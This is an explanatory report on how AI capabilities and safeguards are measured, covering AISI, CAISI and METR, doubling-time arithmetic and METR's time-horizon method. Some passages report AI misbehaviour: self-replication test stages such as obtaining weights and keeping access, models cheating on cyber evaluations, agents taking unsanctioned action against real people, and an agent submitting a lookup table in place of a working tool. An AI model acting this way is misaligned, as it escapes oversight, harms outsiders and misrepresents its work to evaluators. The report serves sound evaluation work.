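# How fast frontier AI capabilities and safeguards are changing, and how well the doubling times are measured

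## Who measures AI progress, and what a doubling time means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the leading examples are large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which companies offer as chatbots and increasingly as agents that do long tasks on their own. Since 2023 a few government and nonprofit bodies outside these companies have tried to measure how fast the models are improving and how well their developers protect them against misuse.

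Evidence on capabilities comes from test scores, the length of tasks that models can finish, attacks on simulated computer networks, indices that combine many tests, and records of real work. Evidence on safeguards comes mainly from experts who try to break them and record how long it takes. Much of the capability evidence is reported to the public as a doubling time, which is fairly easy to misread.

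### The institutes and their access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for creating it: developers test their own models to no common standard, and only governments can test for national security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. AISI has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public overview of its results.

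AISI tests leading models before and after release. In 2025 it reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also supplied non-public tools and details of their defences for its work on protections against misuse. The companies cooperate voluntarily, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has objected that AISI can access a model only if its developer agrees, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (2024). AISI does not certify models as safe or unsafe. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI shares its findings with developers, who use them to strengthen their products, and the findings also inform policy. AISI publishes trend reports, papers, posts on individual models and open-source testing software, but it withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, so outsiders cannot rerun those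 tests.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It also works through voluntary agreements, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

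CAISI has since changed its name and now publishes less. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre now uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) on its website. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It still issues guidance on method, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps its users. But the latest model assessment on NIST's news list is a joint one with AISI from July 2026, so CAISI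 adds little to the public record for the second half of the year.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. It devised the time horizon, the measure used for most published doubling times. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, although it uses model access and large amounts of free computing that they provide. Its publications include reviews of companies' own risk reports and, in 2026, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR has limited staff and does not publish measurements for every leading model. It warns readers not to treat its running table of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as a complete record.

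AISI and METR are less independent of each other than their different legal forms suggest. AISI is among METR's donors, the two are partners, and AISI used METR's method to estimate its own time horizons. Because their tasks differ, agreement between their results is still some evidence for those results, but a flaw in the shared method would affect both.

### How a test works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To test whether it can do a piece of work, evaluators run it inside software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model instructions, lets it use tools such as a command line, feeds the results back to it, and repeats the loop. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. A published result for a model is therefore often a result for one particular agent, and the same model may do better or worse in another scaffold.

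The loop stops when the agent finishes or reaches its token limit. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million of them per attempt on the cyber security tasks it uses to estimate doubling times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that this limit is deliberately low, because a fixed limit keeps results comparable over time. The low limit also means that the results understate what the models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a single headline score doesn't show which limit was chosen.

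Evaluators test models on a fixed set of tasks called a task suite. Some suites consist of questions. Others contain practical exercises, such as breaking into a small test system to find a hidden string of text, or writing out a laboratory procedure. A program checks the answers where it can, and a second language model may mark open-ended work against a scoring guide. Suites change over the years. METR (2026), for example, enlarged its own from 170 tasks to 228 in January. Evaluators also keep many tasks private, since a model may have been trained on published ones. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI made this argument to the news site FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) when his company released a chemistry test built with CAISSI.

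METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. This work to get the model's best performance is called elicitation. They then run the model six independent times on every task in a separate, larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs where the agent got its score by a trick, and check whether the token budget was sufficient.

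Evaluators need to run each task several times because an agent that solves it once may fail the next time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. AISI normally has an agent attempt each task ten times.

A success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, so evaluators collect a human baseline. The baseline can be a score, as when AISI had people with doctorates answer its biology and chemistry questions, or a time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They start each task without prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what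 a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time. Where no one has timed a person on a task, evaluators often use an expert's estimate.

None of these choices follows an agreed standard. CAISI's own draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, early 2026), describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

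### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the stretch in which that factor is two. A quantity that starts at N and has a doubling time of d months will stand at N × 2^(t/d) after t months. Setting t to 12 gives the yearly factor:

yearly factor = 2^(12/d)

Something that doubles every 8 months doubles 12/8 = 1.5 times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Shorter doubling times soon lead to much larger values, as the last column shows for a task length that starts at one hour.

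| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly factor | One hour becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8 | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.55 | 5.9 | about 34 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.33 | 10 | about 100 hours |

Some writers prefer yearly growth factors to doubling times. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the growth in METR's measure at about 10 times a year, compared with roughly 3 times a year before 2024. Those factors correspond to doubling times of about 3.6 and 7.6 months, respectively.

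A one-month difference matters more when the doubling time is short. Going from 8 months to 7 raises yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 3.3-fold, while going from 4.7 to 3.7 raises it from 5.9-fold to 9.5-fold. Two studies with similar doubling times can therefore imply quite different growth in the years ahead.

One can also compute a doubling time for something that is not growing exponentially. Suppose the longest task a model could finish were one hour today and grew by one hour every year. It would double in the first year, take two more years to double again, and then four. Anyone who measured only the first year would report a doubling time of twelve months and greatly overestimate the task length in the fifth. For this reason, evaluators fit an exponential curve to a series of models and read the doubling time off the curve. The number summarises the models included in the fit. AISI calls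 its own fit an imperfect model and says it is not a prediction.

### Scores, task lengths and "capability"

Reports on AI progress often merge three claims: that test scores have risen, that models complete longer tasks, and that models have become more capable. The summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, states that performance "in some areas is doubling every eight months". That figure measures only the growth, from early 2023 to mid-2025, in the length of task that models complete half the time in AISI's cyber suite.

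A test score has no natural doubling. It usually runs from 0 to 100%, so a model that has gone from 40% to 80% cannot double again. The size of a gain also depends on how it is counted. A model that moves from 90% to 95% has raised its success rate by about a twentieth but halved its failure rate. METR (2026), in a July survey of ways to measure ability, suggests counting "nines" of reliability where errors are costly, so that 90%, 99% and 99.9% are equal steps apart. The same test results would trace a different curve on that scale. Scores also depend on the mix of tasks, since adding easy questions to the suite would raise every model's percentage without any change in the models.

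Task length is different because it is measured in time, which has a true zero. A two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task, whichever model is being tested, so "the length doubled" has a definite meaning, provided the success rate stays fixed. The length is human working time, used as a proxy for difficulty; the AI agent typically finishes much faster. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

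Results in this unit still depend on the test conditions. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, and specifies that this assumes 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI's setup, and tasks that resemble those in its suite. A doubling time needs the same qualifications, plus the period that the fit covers.

"Capability" has no unit of its own. METR's July survey derives about ten measures of ability from two curves, one for the score an agent reaches at each level of spending and one for the score a human reaches. These measures can change at different rates. If a new model reaches last year's score at half the cost, ability has doubled by a measure of cost-efficiency, but the top score may not have changed. METR expects that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks would range over several orders of magnitude,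 so a doubling in software is weak evidence of the level in other fields and does not establish the rate there either. A claim that capability doubles every so many months is best read as a claim about task length in a particular suite, and without such a measurement it has no definite meaning.

### Why safeguards need their own tests

Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate monitoring systems that catch harmful outputs before the user sees them, and try to detect and ban malicious users. An attack that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak, and one that works across a range of harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak.

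Capability tests and safeguard tests require different safeguard settings. To test whether a model could help build a weapon, evaluators need it to try, because a refusal would look like inability. This is one reason CAISI receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguard tests need the defences fully in place and measure how much work it takes to defeat them, for instance in hours of expert time. Those hours are not comparable to the hours of a time horizon, so a doubling in one cannot offset a doubling in the other.

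AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of scientific knowledge, and their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences seems to matter far more. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system does not understand.

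## Government test scores in biology, chemistry, cyber security and autonomy

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 contains the broadest public set of government test scores, covering language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Scores rose in every field, and the best models overtook people with doctorates on several biology and chemistry tests. Nearly all of these results are percentages or marks on a fixed scale, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. The reliability of a particular rise also depends on how AISI drew its charts.

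### How to read the curves

Each chart plots models by release date, with a stepped line showing the best score so far. The line therefore represents the leading model at each date, not the typical new release. Because every score has some random error and the line keeps only the highest scores, it will tend to sit a little above the true level.

To get a model's score, AISI works out a success rate for each task, so that three successes in ten attempts count as 0.3, and then averages these rates across tasks. The error bars show the standard error of that average:

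standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks, and n is the number of tasks. An s of 0.4 is plausible when a model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. The standard error is then about 2.4 percentage points with 280 questions and about 12 points with 11 tasks, the number used for AISI's self-replication score. More attempts at the same 11 tasks would reduce the error only slightly, because most of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, so if several depend on the same skill, the true uncertainty is larger than the error bar.

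Language models grade the written answers in biology and chemistry. AISI says that checking the quality of these graders is a significant focus of its work on methods. A grader biased towards long, well-organised answers could give newer models credit for their style, although nothing in the published results shows that this happened.

AISI doesn't name the models or their developers because it wants to show broad trends, not rank companies. This means outsiders can't match a point on a chart to the same model's results elsewhere. AISI dates each point by the model's first release, but it tested later versions of some models released before 2025. If the later versions were better, the early part of the curve is too high and progress looks slower than it was.

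AISI acknowledges this, and adds that it may understate what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further on a chosen kind of task) and gives them less computing power per attempt than they could use. This lowers the whole curve, but it changes the slope only if the size of the understatement has changed over time.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Experts with relevant doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. In 2022 models scored about 40% below the experts in biology. A model first outscored the experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter of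 that year. By 2025 the best model scored about 60% above the experts in biology.

"60% above" is relative to the experts' average of 38%, so the best model scored about 61%, a lead of 23 percentage points. The ratio also depends on who sat the test. AISI accepted four or more years in biosecurity policy, for example, as equivalent to a doctorate, and the questions cover more than any one researcher's speciality. The same model would have been 22% above experts who averaged 50%, and about 100% above experts who averaged 30%.

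A perfect score would be 163% above the experts' score in biology but 108% above it in chemistry, so the same percentage lead in both subjects does not mean equal performance.

Some of the questions ask for advice on common problems in an experiment. Experts scored 44% on these troubleshooting questions in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did. The most advanced systems scored roughly 83% in biology, almost 90% above the experts' score, which leaves little room for further gains.

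A harder version adds images to the text. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on its three tasks, which AISI ran 20 times per model. In the second quarter of 2025, a model beat the experts for the first time, on two of the three tasks. On the task where experts scored 64%, a perfect score would be only 56% higher than theirs.

AISI also had models write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A grading system built on two language models marks each protocol out of 10. A mark below 5 means at least one essential component is missing, so the protocol is not feasible. AISI checked the marks by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The threshold at 5 has a clear meaning, but the distances between marks do not, so a protocol marked 8 is not necessarily twice as good as one marked 4.

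These scores measure models working alone. AISI tested whether the models help people by asking non-experts to write a protocol, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for the group with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. The practical size of the effect depends on the two groups' success rates, which AISI's report does not give. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply that 54% of the AI group did, with an interval of 41% to 66%. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be 82%. The whole interval for the odds ratio is well above 1, the value for no effect, so the study is good evidence that the models helped with this written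 task.

It is less clear how much the models helped with hands-on laboratory work. AISI reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no numbers, and the link between use and success may arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work more carefully.

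A separate 2025 laboratory study, by the research group Active Site, did not find that models made novices more successful. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' transcripts. They found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. Models from mid-2025 could therefore beat experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions and still mislead novices in practice, so the written scores are probably a poor guide to how much those models helped novices.

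### Cyber security

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice (under a year of experience), practitioner, and expert (typically more than ten years). The tasks test skills such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in code. Models first averaged above 20% on the non-expert tasks in late 2022 and on the apprentice tasks in late 2024.

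Success rates rose most steeply on the apprentice tasks. AISI found that the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by the third quarter of 2025. A model first completed an expert-level task in the second quarter of 2025.

The 50% figure is an average over many tasks, whereas the expert-level milestone needed only one success. That success shows that the success rate on expert-level tasks had risen above zero, but it doesn't show that the model matches someone with ten years' experience. Human experience is also a rough guide to which tasks are hard for a model. As AISI acknowledged in a post quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AI struggles with some tasks that are quick for people and easily completes others that people find hard.

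### Autonomy

AISI's autonomy tests measure how well models work on their own. Some are software tasks, which AISI groups by how long a human expert would need: up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of the longest tasks. By mid-2025 they completed 42% on average. The times are experts' estimates, and the longest group has no stated upper limit, so readers cannot infer from the 42% success rate how long a task the models could complete.

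The other main group tests skills that a model would need to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. AISI's benchmark for this, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, and the trend uses 11 of them. They include simplified versions of buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

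That average covers four stages on which models do unequally well. In the third quarter of 2025 the top scores were:

| Stage | Top score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining a copy of the model's weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Copying the model onto the new computers | 46% |
| Keeping access to them | 70% |

To copy itself in the real world, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence undetected. If one model had all four top scores and success at each stage were independent, it would complete the chain about 22% of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70), even in AISI's simplified conditions. AISI warns that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself, or that it would try to do so unprompted.

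### Why these scores have no doubling time

The RepliBench result shows the problem with turning a score into a growth rate. If the score rose from 5% to 60% over the 28 months from spring 2023 to summer 2025, there are three quite different growth rates, depending on what one counts.

| Quantity | Start | End | Change | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 60% | 12-fold rise | doubles every 8 months |
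| Failure rate | 95% | 40% | 2.4-fold fall | halves every 22 months |
| Odds of success | 0.053 | 1.5 | 28.5-fold rise | doubles every 6 months |

The success rate could not have kept doubling every 8 months, because one more doubling would take it to 120%. The 8-month figure matches AISI's doubling time for the length of cyber tasks only by coincidence.

The figure also depends heavily on the starting score, which AISI gives only as less than 5%. If the true score was 2%, it rose thirtyfold and the implied doubling time falls below six months. With 11 tasks, a difference between 2% and 5% could easily be due to chance.

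Odds have no upper limit, so unlike percentages they can keep doubling. Odds of 1.5 would double to 3, which is a success rate of 75%. But odds depend on the mix of tasks, just as percentages do.

The choice of tasks also shapes the curve. Even if models improve at a steady pace, their score barely changes while most tasks are too hard for them, climbs quickly once they reach the difficulty of most tasks, and rises slowly when only the hardest remain. The apprentice cyber scores follow the first part of this pattern. They hardly changed around the start of 2024, then rose about 40 points by late 2025. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether progress sped up in that period or the models just reached the difficulty of a typical apprentice task.

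Dividing a score by an expert baseline still leaves a ceiling, at some fixed number other than 100%. AISI's charts are more useful for showing when the best model first passed a given mark, such as the experts' score in biology or half of the apprentice cyber tasks. A series of these dates can show that models are improving, and roughly when, without assuming a shape of growth or estimating a rate.

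### Scores published in 2026

The cyber scores went out of date fastest. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even under the institute's usual token limit. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours. ITPro reported that AISI thought the suite had become too short to show where the models start to fail.

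A test in this state is saturated, meaning scores are so high that they no longer separate one strong model from another. The suite may not contain the same tasks as the four-level chart, so the 50% and nearly 100% scores can't be compared directly. Even so, the 2025 description of models as completing half of apprentice tasks and an occasional expert one is out of date. High scores still need checking, because AISI reported in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

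CAISI has not published an equivalent of the Trends Report. Its joint assessment with AISI in July found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The assessment compared models at a single date, so it doesn't show a trend.

AISI has published less on autonomy. Its posts up to late October 2026 include no new scores for the hour-long software tasks or for RepliBench. The 42% score on the software tasks is almost certainly out of date, because models now complete cyber tasks of up to 12 hours. The RepliBench scores are more than a year old and are best read as a minimum for current models. In 2025 AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted, and it has published none since. However, AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations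 in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge in July 2026.

AISI has not publicly updated its biology and chemistry question scores either. Its team for these subjects shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), so newer, unpublished scores may exist.

AISI and SecureBio released a new kind of biology test in October 2026. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can rebuild selected functions of three published AI tools for biology. The agents had training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The score is the rebuilt tool's result as a percentage of the original tool's result on the same metric. Each agent made three attempts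 under each condition.

On the simplest tool, all four agents tested averaged between 99% and 102%, so the task was already saturated. On the next tool, with the full paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% and the Chinese model Qwen3.8-2.4T averaged 76.7%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think scores above 100% show that agents optimised harder for the one metric they were scored on, rather than treating them as evidence of a better tool.

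OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% on the most complex tool, but the score is misleading. The agent submitted a lookup table of known structures instead of training a working tool, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues count as a failure. Claude Opus 5 scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% in its three attempts with the full paper, so its result is 60% if one reports the best attempt and 23% if one reports the average. Muthupandiyan and colleagues mostly use the best attempt in their text, on the grounds that anyone who wanted a copy would try several times and keep the closest match. AISI's 2025 scores average over all attempts, so the two sets of figures measure different things.

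Two of the three tools have public code, which may have been in the models' training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence consistent with memorisation but could not tell how much it raised the scores. They also tried to test Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, but it refused the task. The published results therefore cover the strongest models that would do the task, which may not have been the strongest that existed.

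## How METR estimates time horizons and their doubling time

METR's time horizon converts a model's successes and failures into a task length, measured in human working time, which avoids the ceiling on percentage scores. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted one scale for models from GPT-2 (2019) to the leading models of 2025, because most benchmarks saturate quickly and share no common unit.

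### Timing people and running models

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps in a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR included these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task was to write a script to convert data from one format to another. The remaining seven were eight-hour machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench.

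Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For the 21 tasks with no human times, they used researchers' estimates.

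People often failed the longer tasks. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR leaves failed attempts out when it estimates a task's length. Hard tasks may therefore look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest never finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation it tested changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

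Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent on the same tasks, about eight times per task (METR now uses six runs), and recorded each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, an agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR groups tasks that are variants of one another into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a task with no variants, instead of nine times as much.

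### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. METR fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures across the whole suite. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

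The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β. The slope also determines the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original suite, which makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. This is consistent with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. A slope of 0.25 would make the 80% horizon almost 50 times shorter. METR excluded benchmarks from its main comparison across fields if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25, because the time humans need for a task is then too weak a predictor of whether a model can do it.

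### A worked example

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours. Going from one hour to four doubles the task length twice, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Each doubling therefore halves the odds, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the two horizons determine the rest of the curve.

| Task length | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
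|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.5 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. This model would complete eight in nine half-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

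Now suppose that the best model a year earlier had a 50% horizon of one hour. The doubling time is the time between the two models divided by the number of doublings:

doubling time = 12 months / log₂(4 hours / 1 hour) = 12 / 2 = 6 months

The doubling time can depend on the success threshold. If the older model's curve had the same slope as the newer model's, its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and the 80% horizon also doubled every six months. But if the older model's curve was steeper and its 80% horizon was already 30 minutes, the 80% horizon doubled only once during the year.

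The 50% and 80% thresholds gave different impressions of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR measured in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Over longer periods, the two thresholds have shown similar growth rates. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80% for models released from 2019 to early 2025.

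### How well the curve fits

A logistic curve falls smoothly as tasks get longer, but a model's success rate doesn't always. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first published results. The model solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours and those failures lowered the whole curve. With so few tasks in each range, a handful of unusually hard ones can change the estimated horizon substantially.

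The difficulty of tasks for AI also rises unevenly with the time they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, so a tenfold gain in time horizon within that range is easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

Errors in the task lengths have a more predictable effect. If METR overestimates some lengths and underestimates others, tasks of different difficulty can get the same estimated length, and the fitted curve becomes flatter than it should be. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR expects this to lower 80% horizons and, for the most capable models, to raise 50% horizons. One approach suggested that correcting for these errors would reduce frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although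 METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

METR also chooses how strongly to penalise extreme values in the fit (regularisation). In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in this step, so horizons for the same model can differ between reports written before and after that date.

### Intervals around a horizon

METR uses a bootstrap to see how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. It draws new samples from its own data by picking task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, and then runs within those tasks. For each sample, it fits the curve and calculates the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

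These intervals are wide. In METR's January 2026 results, OpenAI's o3 has a 50% horizon of 121 minutes, with an interval from 74 to 201 minutes. Intervals get wider when a model can solve most of the longest tasks, because there are too few failures to estimate its horizon precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

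Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers the estimates for every model. This shifts the trend line down but leaves its slope much the same.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the dates on which developers first announced the models:

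log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

If dates are in months, b is the number of doublings per month and the doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to models that were at the frontier when they came out. The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is almost 12 doublings in about six years, or roughly one every six months. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This is partly because o3 lies above the line, which Kwa and colleagues took as a sign that progress may have sped up since 2024.

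An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. If all horizons were ten times too long, the trend line would have the same slope, but models would reach any given length about 23 months later than it implies (3.3 doublings of 207 days). Errors that differ between short and long tasks do change the slope. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would take after a few hours getting to know the code. Compared with the times METR's contractors took, these estimates were especially low for the easiest problems. That makes the weaker models' horizons too short and overstates how fast horizons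 have grown.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the trend holds for messier tasks. They rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or a resource is limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. This is evidence that the trend is not limited to the cleanest tasks in the suite, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because even the messier tasks had automatic scoring.

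Forecasts depend heavily on which period's trend is extended. Kwa and colleagues extended the full trend, and their central estimate was that the first model with a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of human work, would arrive in mid-2029. Extending only the trend from 2024 and early 2025 would move the date up to around 2027, but that trend is based on only seven frontier models.

### TH1, TH1.1 and TH2

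METR has changed the suite twice. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring and tasks that agents could pass with a trick. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

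The new suite changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

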